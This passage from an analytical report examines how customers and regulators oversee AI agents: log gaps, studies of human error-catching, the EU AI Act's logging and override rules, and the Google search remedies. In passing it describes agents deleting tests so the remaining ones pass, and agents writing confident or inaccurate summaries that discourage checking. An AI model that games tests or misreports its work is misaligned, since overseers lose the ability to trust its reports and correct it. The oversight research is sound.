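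However, an informative signal is not always useful to a customer. An employer can respond to weak evidence by changing pay by a few dollars, but a customer either switches vendors or doesn't. Holmström noted a similar caveat for employers limited to simple contracts, such as a fixed bonus for reaching a target. Weak evidence helps a customer only if it tips a decision or adds up with other evidence.

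Each response also requires different information. To correct an instruction, a developer needs the details of one task in time for the next. To decide whether to switch vendors, the company needs totals it can compare between them. A lawsuit may depend on a two-year-old record that shows whether the customer's instructions or the vendor's product caused the damage. A vendor that improves its live display but deletes logs sooner would therefore help the developer but make it harder to establish fault in a lawsuit.

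Customers won't think of any of these responses if they don't connect a bad result with the vendor. Google's advertisers, for example, blamed rising prices on the season.

### Random gaps and permanent gaps

The harm from an incomplete record depends on which entries are missing, as well as how many. Imagine that an agent takes three bad actions during a task. Each appears in the log with probability *v*, and a reader notices half of those that appear. The chance that the reader notices at least one is

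1 − (1 − 0.5*v*)³.

With a complete log, *v* is 1 and the chance is 87.5%. If only 40% of actions appear, it falls to 48.8%.

This assumes the gaps are random. If the three actions are of the same kind, the log may show all of them or none. In that case, at 40% visibility, the chance of noticing at least one is 0.4 × 87.5%, or 35%.

The difference grows when the agent repeats its mistakes. Suppose it takes the same three bad actions every week for ten weeks. With random gaps, the reader has a 99.9% chance of noticing at least one. If the vendor instead permanently hides some kinds of action, with a 60% chance that these three are among them, the reader's chance cannot exceed 40% however many weeks pass.

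OpenAI's encryption of messages to subagents and Google's threshold for rare searches both create permanent gaps in what overseers can see. Showing customers a random tenth of the hidden messages would reveal much less to rivals than showing all of them, and customers could still estimate how often the main agent garbles an instruction. But the sample usually wouldn't help someone investigate a particular accident.

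Readers also miss things. The last row of the table assumes that half of them never open the log and the other half notice everything in it.

| Chance of noticing at least one of three bad actions | Complete log | 40% of actions appear |
|---|---|---|
| Random gaps, and readers notice half of what appears | 87.5% | 48.8% |
| The log shows all three actions or none | 87.5% | 35.0% |
| Random gaps, and half of readers never open the log | 50.0% | 39.2% |

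In the last case, restoring the whole log raises detection by only 11 percentage points. A shorter log can lead to more detection than a complete one. If it shows 70% of actions, has no permanent gaps, and is short enough that readers notice 80% of the actions shown, the chance of detection rises to 91.5%.

Gaps in Google's search query report can be costly in a similar way. Suppose the flower shop spends $10,000 a month on clicks and wastes $2,000 of it on bad matches. If the report hides a fifth of the spending and the waste is evenly spread, the shop can find $1,600 of the waste. But unusual searches may well be worse matches than common ones. If the hidden fifth contains 60% of the waste, the shop can find only $800.

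The shop would also underestimate the problem. The visible rows contain $800 of waste in $8,000 of spending, or 10%, while the true figure for the whole budget is 20%. The 60% waste rate for the hidden rows is only an illustration, because outsiders can't see how many bad matches those rows contain.

### Can people correct a machine's mistakes?

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides some of the best evidence that they can. In August 2016 the county's child-welfare hotline began using software that scored reports of possible neglect or abuse from 1 to 20. Staff decided which cases to investigate, but the software labelled some high-risk cases "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate those. The fault made some of the scores wrong.

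*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) analysed 11,802 cases. Staff investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, but also 57% of those wrongly given that label. They did better with cases the software had scored too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that deserved a higher score and about 30% of the rest. Their judgement was often right, since more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

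The study has limits. Staff still investigated most of the wrongly labelled cases, and many of the errors were small. It also examined past decisions, so it can't isolate what helped staff catch the mistakes. The researchers think one important reason staff caught them was that they could still hear the caller's account and check the county's records, which contained the correct information. Another was that staff had learned to do the job without the score.

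Access to an independent source is particularly important for overseeing AI agents. A developer who sees only an agent's summary, like a hotline worker who sees only the score, has nothing to check it against. To catch an error as the Allegheny staff did, the developer would need to look at the changed files.

People also value control for reasons unrelated to catching errors. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to forecast students' results on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants knew that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to either accept its forecasts unchanged or rely on their own. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could replace half of the forecasts.

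The amount of control hardly mattered, as long as people had some. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. When they could adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% chose it, compared with 71% for a limit of 5 and 68% for a limit of 2.

Participants who could change the model's forecasts were more accurate because more of them used the model, not because they were better forecasters. Removing an override may therefore drive customers away from automation that outperforms them. But a vendor could also keep customers happy with an override that is too weak to be useful, such as one that lets them change a forecast by only 2 percentiles when the model is wrong by 40.

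### What people find in an agent's trace

Unlike the hotline staff, overseers of AI agents have to find an error somewhere in a long series of actions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three small studies of people using Magentic-UI, whose agent works in a web browser. The system displays the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

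In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm supervised three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

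Another 12 people then checked finished tasks using three kinds of summary. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a list of the task's requirements. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process, but a sensible series of steps can still contain a wrong date or price.

The researchers built a new interface around the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 more people. Participants found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right. A study of 12 people could easily miss a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence suggests that an interface shouldn't be judged by how well informed its users feel.

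In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results. They turned finished agent runs into interactive diagrams and asked 20 regular users of AI agents to look for mistakes. Participants understood the runs better and found more errors with the diagrams than with only the prompt view. They succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence instead of trusting one.

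Wu and colleagues found that diagrams helped when compared with having no such view of the process. In the earlier study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared a flowchart with other summaries, and the flowchart did worst. A diagram can therefore be a useful addition and still not be the best way to find mistakes.

Outside the laboratory, few people review the whole record. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers often treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct. An agent can delete 40 tests and still pass all the others. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a study of four software engineers who paid less attention as a task went on and overlooked details in the assistant's output.

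Even careful readers may disagree about what a trace means. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), annotators judged whether an agent had genuinely verified its work. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An agent that only repeats a calculation, for example, may appear to check the result.

According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed agent runs nevertheless contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, or about 63% of all failed runs, no agent acted on it. These figures concern agents, not human readers, but they show that a complete record often contains the evidence a better checker would need.

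The same research examined 44 runs in which an agent had failed to verify the work properly. In six of them, the original fault was a corrupted handoff. An overseer who can't read messages between agents would struggle to trace such a fault, although these six cases don't show how common it is in Codex.

Overseers can use language models to search agents' logs for particular kinds of behaviour, as *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes. In that paper, agents had broken an instruction in their final answer on more than 60% of failed tasks in two benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). An accuracy score would have shown only that they failed. If customers can have software search the logs, the fact that people rarely read long ones is a poor reason to withhold them.

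### When more information makes people worse

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides a stronger argument against showing everything. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with the help of a statistical model. Some saw how the model worked, including that it added $350,000 for each bathroom in a New York apartment. Others saw the same predictions without the calculation.

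The model came in two versions, one using two features of each apartment and the other using eight. Seeing the calculation helped people anticipate the simpler version's predictions, but in the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature calculation were the worst at anticipating the model's predictions. The researchers also showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced too high. People who could see the calculation stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't, both in the first experiment and in the second, which used lower prices typical of the whole United States.

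The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth, but largely vanished among people who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers had distracted people from the bathrooms.

These were large, randomised experiments, and three of the four found the effect, so they are good evidence that transparency can backfire. Their findings apply most directly to displays that explain how a system generally works. An action log is different because an entry such as "deleted 40 tests" is itself a sign of trouble. But an overseer can miss that entry among thousands of routine ones, much as participants overlooked the bathrooms.

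The researchers themselves benefited from the model's transparency, because they could see from its calculation that it would overvalue extra bathrooms and chose the odd apartments for that reason. The same information distracted people making quick estimates but helped specialists looking for weaknesses. The researchers suggest hiding such details until a user asks for them. That supports Anthropic's decision to switch reasoning summaries off by default, but not removing the details altogether.

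The experiments also show that, on ordinary apartments, people would have been more accurate if they had simply followed the model. An overseer who intervenes often may therefore do harm, even if the ability to intervene is valuable in rare cases.

### Does using agents erode the skills needed to oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better logs and explanations won't be enough, because using AI agents weakens the abilities that overseers need. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation". The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare cases when they are needed.

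Attention lapses, and in the Anthropic-commissioned experiment described earlier, testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. People can also show automation bias, following an automated recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. Studies cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that time pressure and complex tasks increase this bias and that having to answer for a decision reduces it. A break can help a tired overseer recover, but it won't restore a skill they have lost.

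The evidence that overseers of agents lose skills over months or years is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues, who review existing research and ran no experiment of their own, cite early findings that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions. But supervising an agent differs from writing an essay, and lower connectivity doesn't prove that someone has lost the ability to do the work alone. They also cite developers who say they feel distant from the code they have to review. These reports are relevant but don't measure how many errors the developers miss.

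The Allegheny study is consistent with their argument but doesn't confirm it. Staff who caught wrong scores had learned the job before the software arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The data cover only the first 17 months, so they can't show whether the experienced staff became worse after that.

People may adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the two differ because a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for which those people are responsible. That difference is real, but it does not show that people can't adapt. People may also need some of the old skills less if automated reviewers catch more errors than people do.

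Their most speculative claim is that poor oversight could lead to even worse oversight. If vendors train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking. They present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

A company could test the claim about skills by planting errors in an agent's work. It could check whether developers who still write code catch more of them than those who only supervise, then repeat the test a year later. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries and recommend them as a routine check on overseers. The payroll company, for example, might put a wrong overtime rate in a test copy of its software and see who notices.

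If overseers' skills do decline, restoring a deleted log will help less than its supporters hope. But overseers who are losing their skills need clearer evidence than experts do, and hiding the agent's work gives them even less practice. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary, but they also want companies to have staff do some work without AI, take breaks, and record their own decisions before seeing the agent's.

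### Which information helps, and when

While an agent is working, overseers need a small amount of information about unusual or irreversible actions before the agent takes them. For the payroll company, this might be an alert that the agent is about to change the rules for seven states when the request named only Ohio. A developer who had already written down which rules should change could better judge the alert.

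Public descriptions of agents rarely explain when a user can intervene. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 research papers, technical guides and other public documents about agents. They found clear descriptions of traces in 37, but clear information about where someone could stop the agent in only six, and about how to recover from a mistake in two. Vendors may have controls that they don't describe publicly. But if a user receives the trace only after an agent has sent payments, for example, the user is left responsible for finding mistakes when it is too late to prevent them.

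After an accident, the record should be as complete as possible. Security staff who want to know who deleted a tax table can search a 10,000-line log without reading it all. They also need the original entries to check the agent's account because, as *HANSEL* (2026) points out, users can verify an agent's summary only by going back to what the agent did.

Holmström showed that an employer can benefit from a signal and still save money by collecting it only when results are bad. The payroll company can do the same by storing logs and opening them only after something goes wrong. This works only if the vendor has provided readable logs.

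Someone deciding whether to renew a contract needs failure rates and costs, measured the same way over time, more than individual log entries. A person harmed by the agent needs different information. On Shi and DiFranzo's account, the warehouse worker in Ohio who is owed eight hours of overtime should be able to find out what the agent did to that payment, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible, and how to get it corrected. The worker doesn't need the full log, which would also expose colleagues' pay.

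## Laws and standards that require controls, records and overrides

Some laws already require vendors to provide controls, records or human review. A law can require a specific feature, such as a stop button. It can require a result, such as a pilot being able to intervene, and let the manufacturer decide how to achieve it. Or it can require a process, such as having a person review a decision within two weeks. A vendor can't later remove a feature the law specifically requires, but if the law requires only a result, the vendor can remove any feature the result doesn't depend on.

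The EU's AI Act combines all three approaches and covers many kinds of product, but its rules on logs and human oversight don't apply yet.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act calls the vendor the "provider" and the organisation that uses the product, usually the vendor's customer, the "deployer". Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants. Suppose a recruitment agency in Dublin buys a program that scores applicants and rejects those with low scores.

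The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the program to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and let the agency monitor the program. The article lists specific entries only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those systems must record, among other things, when each use began and ended and who checked a match. The recruitment program's vendor therefore has to work out which events are relevant.

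The European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions that explain the program's accuracy, its known risks and the measures for human oversight. "Where relevant", they must also describe the mechanisms that let the agency collect, store and interpret the logs. The agency couldn't interpret an encrypted entry like the messages between Codex agents. But a vendor might argue that it has to describe only the mechanisms its product has, which weakens the article as support for readable logs. The article also doesn't require vendors to show a model's reasoning, since the instructions must cover the program's ability to explain its output only "where applicable".

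The European Commission's *Article 14*, the main rule on controls, requires the vendor to design the program, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The agency's overseers must be able to monitor it, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse a decision. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state, with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. For the recruitment program, a safe state might mean that no more rejections go out and a person takes over the waiting applications.

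However, the vendor has to enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate" and build measures into the product only "when technically feasible". It can also specify measures for the customer to carry out. Instead of building a review screen, for instance, it could tell the agency to have a recruiter read a sample of the rejected applications. That may work for a program that scores 20 applicants a day, but probably not for one that scores 20,000. A regulator could object in the second case, because Article 14 also requires the measures to match the product's risks and autonomy.

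The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the agency, as the customer, to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend the program if it has reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. The agency must also keep the logs for at least six months, but only those "under their control". Article 19 gives the vendor a matching duty for the logs it controls. Someone should therefore have the records, but neither article gives the agency a right to copies of the logs on the vendor's servers.

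### Removing a feature after the sale

Once these rules apply, the vendor can't lawfully remove the recruitment program's only stop control, because the product would no longer comply with Article 14. The Act calls such a change a "substantial modification". The definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* covers changes that the vendor did not plan in its initial conformity assessment and that affect whether the product meets the high-risk requirements, as well as changes to the product's intended purpose. A substantial modification means repeating the conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets those requirements before it goes on sale. For recruitment software, the vendor carries out this assessment itself.

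The EU AI Act does not stop a vendor that exceeds its minimum requirements from later cutting back to them. Suppose a recruitment agency uses a program that gives a detailed list of reasons for each candidate's score, and the vendor later replaces the list with one sentence. The Act allows this change if recruiters can still interpret the score well enough to satisfy Articles 13 and 14, even if the agency relied on the list to find mistakes.

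Article 13 requires the instructions to list any changes that the vendor had settled on by the time of the initial assessment. The agency would at least have a chance to read about a planned reduction in controls or visibility before buying the program.

### When the rules start to apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 along with most other high-risk rules. Guides written before that summer often give the old deadline for high-risk systems, 2 August 2026.

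| High-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Used in a listed area, such as recruitment (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the Omnibus, the delay was mainly because both the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late.

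The delay matters even after 2027 because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start. If the vendor sells the first copy of its recruitment program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a significant design change.

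This gives vendors a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid large redesigns. The exemption may not last long for online software, which changes every few weeks, but that depends largely on which changes regulators consider significant. If they count removing an override as a significant design change, the vendor would have to bring the whole product up to the Act's requirements. Otherwise, the vendor could remove the override and keep the exemption.

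The Omnibus also allows exceptions for some products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit requirements such as those on logs and oversight because other EU safety law gives equal or better protection.

### Whether the Act covers a coding agent

Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Software development is not one of them. A general coding agent like Codex or Claude Code therefore normally falls outside Articles 12 to 14, and those articles would not require OpenAI to make the messages between its agents readable.

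The customer's industry doesn't change this by itself. If the payroll company had clients in Ireland and used a coding agent to maintain their software, it would still be using the agent to write code. A program that decided which employees to promote would probably be high-risk, but the coding agent that helped write it would not be high-risk for that reason alone.

The product's intended purpose depends heavily on how the vendor describes it. The definition covers sales material as well as instructions, so a vendor that advertised its agent for ranking job applicants could not easily call it a general tool. Even if a system's use is on the list, the vendor may treat the system as exempt if it meets certain conditions and the vendor concludes that it poses no significant risk. The vendor must document that conclusion and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment.

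Customers can also become subject to the high-risk rules by changing a system's purpose. If the payroll company starts using its general agent to rank applicants for jobs in Ireland, it becomes the provider under Article 25 and must meet the requirements for logs and oversight. But it can't make the messages between subagents readable, because the text is on OpenAI's servers.

Article 25 requires the original vendor to give the new provider the information and technical access it needs. The Omnibus added fines for breaking that rule. However, the duty doesn't apply if the original vendor has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, which it can do in its terms. The payroll company would then be legally responsible but have no right under this article to the vendor's help.

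Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps between what model developers, product vendors and customers know, and that the EU AI Act's oversight rules are poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people. Article 14 seems flexible enough to require substantial oversight of autonomous agents, since it calls for more oversight as autonomy increases. The Act's narrow definition of high-risk systems is the bigger obstacle to applying these rules to coding agents.

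The developer of the underlying model has separate duties under the Act, such as documenting the model and, if it is among the most powerful, assessing serious risks. These duties do not entitle the payroll company to a particular log or control.

If a coding agent did become high-risk, the EU's AI Office would generally supervise vendors such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because they build their agents on their own models. The Omnibus lets the office order a vendor to explain its system, give access to it and preserve data. If a vendor refuses, the office can impose penalties for each day of delay. National authorities would still supervise customers such as the payroll company.

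### The technical standards

Articles 12 and 14 of the EU AI Act leave many details open, and technical standards are supposed to fill them in. Following a standard is voluntary, but a vendor that follows one listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers. The standards will therefore strongly influence which logs and overrides customers get.

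The standards are well behind schedule. The Commission requested them in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, with a deadline of April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists that deadline and a later one in August 2025 as missed. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on how vendors manage quality, and those on logging and human oversight were still drafts.

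The logging draft, part of CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. It includes requirements for storing and protecting logs, a section on events that help customers monitor a product, and rules for deciding which events to record, a choice vendors would have to keep reassessing. For an AI agent, it would matter a great deal whether an instruction to a subagent counts as an event to record.

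The draft also relies on an international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft but neither text was finished.

The draft on human oversight is more detailed than Article 14, judging by the contents list in the edition from DIN, Germany's standards body (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). It has separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing a decision. A recruiter using the recruitment program might disregard a score by judging the application without it, override it by putting the applicant through anyway, or reverse the decision by withdrawing a rejection already sent. A product can easily let recruiters disregard a score without letting them withdraw a rejection.

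The draft also divides oversight into reviewing decisions afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. Other sections cover overloaded overseers, tests for automation bias, and the time people have to react, which Boeing misjudged on the 737 MAX.

One section of the draft covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Vendors need an exception for some products, since a person can't approve each decision in a system that makes thousands a second. But a broad exception would let a vendor make its product too fast to supervise and then claim that supervision is infeasible. DIN accepted comments on the draft until 7 October 2026.

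Those comments may not affect the first edition. To speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that if a draft gets a positive result at the comment stage, they can skip the usual formal vote and address the comments in the next edition. They described this as exceptional and temporary. The change could give vendors a usable standard sooner, but a customer who pointed out a weak override requirement might have to wait for the second edition to see it fixed.

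Companies that sell AI products can help write the standards, and Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry involvement could weaken the limits on agents. But engineers from those companies are among the people who know best what a product can record, so excluding them would probably make the standards worse. Opening the process to scrutiny is a better safeguard than excluding them. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who handles complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to improve transparency in how the standards organisations work, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

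### Aircraft controls

Aviation law has long required usable controls. A US rule for large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1302, has applied since 2013 to equipment that pilots use from their seats. The manufacturer must show that trained pilots can safely perform every task the equipment is meant for. The equipment must give pilots the controls and information they need, in a clear form that they can use as quickly as the task demands. It must also behave predictably and let the crew "intervene in a manner appropriate to the task".

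This rule specifies a result rather than a particular switch, so manufacturers can meet it with different cockpit designs. The drawback is that someone has to judge whether a design gives pilots enough control, and they can be wrong.

Aviation rules protect controls against later removal more strongly than the AI Act does, because manufacturers need approval to change an approved aircraft design and so can't quickly disable a cockpit control. But approval protects pilots only if the regulator understands the change, and the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the 737 MAX manual.

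Under the Omnibus, the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules under EU aviation law. The Act's oversight articles will not apply directly to aircraft. Aircraft approval therefore stays in one system, but pilots' controls will depend on how the Commission translates the high-risk requirements into aviation rules.

### Predictive tools in US health software

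A 2024 rule from the US federal office responsible for health information technology required certified health record software to show users facts about the predictive tools supplied with it. These include who developed a tool, what data they trained it on, how they tested it and when it may be unsuitable.

Suppose a hospital's software warns that a patient is likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The doctor could look up whether the developer tested the tool on patients of a similar age. That could help the doctor decide how far to trust the warning, though it would not explain why the tool flagged this patient.

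The rule requires access to a defined set of information, but not an override or a full record of the tool's past predictions. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but many hospitals need certified software to avoid lower payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

While the rule applies, a vendor can't drop the information from a certified product without risking its certification. But in December 2025 the same office proposed removing the requirement as part of wider deregulation. Once a regulator repeals such a rule, a vendor can remove the feature unless its contract with the hospital forbids it. The loss would be easy to miss because the predictions would look the same.

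### Advertisers' data on large platforms

The EU's Digital Markets Act gives advertisers rights to information they can use to check Google's reports. The Act applies to "gatekeepers", very large technology companies that the European Commission has designated, and covers Google's advertising service. On request, Google must give advertisers free access to its tools for measuring performance and to the data they need to verify their ads independently, including data that Google has not combined into totals. Advertisers can also request daily information about the price of each ad and the measures Google used to calculate it.

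The law does not mention search terms. If the flower shop advertised in Europe, it could argue that it can't verify a click on its ad without knowing what the person searched for. Google could reply that rare searches may reveal personal information, which EU privacy law protects. The shop has a better case for seeing the number and cost of clicks from hidden searches than for seeing the exact wording of those searches.

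These provisions mostly specify an outcome, which is that advertisers receive data good enough to carry out their own checks. Google could redesign or rename its search query report as long as advertisers still received what the law requires. The act also forbids gatekeepers from making these rights unduly difficult to use or giving worse service to customers who use them. It limits later reductions in visibility more strongly than most advertisers' contracts do, but only for the data it covers.

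### Feeds without profiling

Under the Digital Services Act, another EU law, very large platforms must offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't use profiling, which here means using personal data about the user to select posts. A platform can change how this alternative works, but it can't remove the option altogether.

A platform can still make a required feature hard to use. Meta's Facebook and Instagram apps offered feeds without profiling, but returned people to the profiled feed after they closed the app or moved to another part of it. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court.

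On 2 October 2025, in preliminary proceedings, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option of a feed not based on profiling easy for Dutch users to find, and to keep their choice in place when they reopened the app. The court considered the automatic return to the profiled feed a prohibited "dark pattern", a design that steers people away from what they want. Meta had two weeks to comply or face a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million.

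The decision is useful beyond social media because the Amsterdam court looked at whether people could in practice keep the setting they had chosen, not only whether the setting existed. A law that required only "an option" might otherwise be read as allowing a vendor to reset that option every day. The same reasoning could apply to an AI vendor that offered readable logs but turned them off after every update, although no equivalent law requires a general coding agent to have them.

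### Human review for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive protects people who find work through apps, such as delivery riders. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If the company behind an app restricts a rider's account, the rider can ask for an explanation and a review. The company must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. If the decision violated the rider's rights, the company must correct it or, if it can't, offer compensation. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account.

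The directive also requires companies to evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. The staff who carry out these evaluations must have the authority to override automated decisions, and the company may not punish them for using it. This unusual protection is sensible because an employee may otherwise hesitate to overrule a system that saves the company money.

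These rules are mainly about process. The company can remove a button from the app as long as riders have another way to request a review, but it can't lawfully stop reviewing decisions. The weakness is that a reviewer may simply repeat the system's answer. The duty to give reasons makes this harder, though the reviewer still needs a log of what led to the restriction.

The directive would not help the Ohio warehouse worker who is owed overtime, because the worker is outside the EU and doesn't work through a platform. A similar process would suit that case well.

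### Microsoft's draft code

Vendors can also make promises that no law requires. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft puts human control ahead of completing a task. A model would have to accept being shut down, and would have to leave unfinished any task it could complete only by getting around the rules.

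These commitments cover the model's behaviour, not the customer's interface. A model that never resists being stopped is safer, but the payroll company also needs a way to stop it and a record of what it had done. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Microsoft can also change the code again, so a customer that depends on a particular control would do better to have it written into the contract.

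## Whether a minimum requirement can be written and enforced

The closest real test of a minimum interface requirement came in the US search case against Google. After ruling that Google was a monopolist, Judge Amit Mehta had to decide whether it must restore the reports and keyword settings it had cut for advertisers. In September 2025 he refused to order either, but required Google to disclose important changes to its ad auctions.

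### Why the search court refused

The government and the states suing with it asked for much more than the old search query report. They wanted data on every search ad Google had shown in the previous 18 months, whether or not anyone clicked. Each entry would include the search, the keyword, the cost, the ad's position on the page and several other figures. Advertisers would be able to download the raw data in real time.

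According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Google already supplied all but one of these figures, but as totals for each search. The court thought separate data for every appearance of an ad went far beyond its finding that Google had trimmed its reports. A Google executive predicted an "explosion" of data. If the flower shop's ads appeared 5,000 times in a month and brought 200 clicks, the shop would get 5,000 entries, although it was missing information on only 40 or so clicks.

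An order to list every search that led to a paid click would have met that objection. It would probably still have failed, because the court also wanted evidence that fuller reports would make search advertising more competitive. None of the plaintiffs' experts offered an opinion on that. Their main witness was Paul Vallez of Skai, a company that sells software for managing ads on several search engines. He testified that more detailed data could lead some advertisers to move money between search engines, but that this was not the data's only purpose. The court didn't find this persuasive, though it accepted that "advertisers would benefit from more data".

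The refusal is therefore weak evidence against requiring such reports for oversight. An antitrust remedy has to restore competition. Google could shorten its reports because it had no strong rivals, but longer reports would not necessarily create rivals. A regulator who wanted customers to be able to check what they pay for would not need to show that longer reports would restore competition.

The court's third objection would arise under any law. The plaintiffs wanted Google to supply "any other metric" that advertisers needed to judge their ads, so that the order would keep up with new products. The court foresaw advertisers demanding data on people's ages, locations and email, and judges having to settle each dispute. Anyone drafting such a rule has to choose between a list that will go out of date and a general phrase that people will argue about.

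The court agreed that strict exact keyword matching fitted the harm it had found. But Google had removed the opt-out in 2014, and the plaintiffs called no advertisers to testify that they still needed it. They relied on Jerath's view that strict matching "still has a role to play" alongside automated bidding, but a Google executive disputed that view. The court would not order a product change on such thin evidence.

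Delay helps the vendor because demand for a control is harder to show after it is removed. Google could measure demand for the opt-out before 2014 by counting the advertisers who used it, but not after the setting was gone. Customers also get used to working without the control. A rule that applies when a vendor removes a control would avoid this problem, because recent usage data would still be available.

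### The disclosure the court ordered

Disclosure fitted the court's findings better, because Google's unannounced price increases had helped it earn monopoly profits. The plaintiffs asked for a monthly report of every change, which a Google executive said could mean thousands of entries a year. The court limited the duty to changes such as those Google expects to raise the typical advertiser's prices by more than a certain percentage. It left the plaintiffs and a committee of technical experts to set that percentage.

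Google's random swapping of the top two ads was supposed to raise the top ad's cost on computers by 5.91%. With a reporting threshold of 10%, Google could make four changes of that size and raise costs by about 26% without reporting any of them. The threshold should therefore apply to the total over a year as well as to each change. The phrase "typical advertiser" leaves another gap, because a change could raise florists' costs by 30% and barely affect anyone else.

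The *Final Judgment* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out the procedure that December. For each change that meets the criteria, Google must give the committee and the plaintiffs either its public notice or its reasons for not publishing one, and the plaintiffs can challenge a notice they find inadequate. Google doesn't have to report experiments, only the permanent changes that result from them. This exemption keeps the number of reports down, but it would have left advertisers unaware of the six-week test in 2017 in which Google charged some of them much higher prices.

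The duty still depended on details that nobody had settled by the following spring. The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 May, reports that the court appointed the first three committee members in January, but they spent until 30 March negotiating the agreements they needed before they could start. The committee still lacked two members, and the plaintiffs had not yet proposed which changes Google must report or how often. Google had sent its first draft of an agreement on access to its source code only in mid-April, and nobody had signed it.

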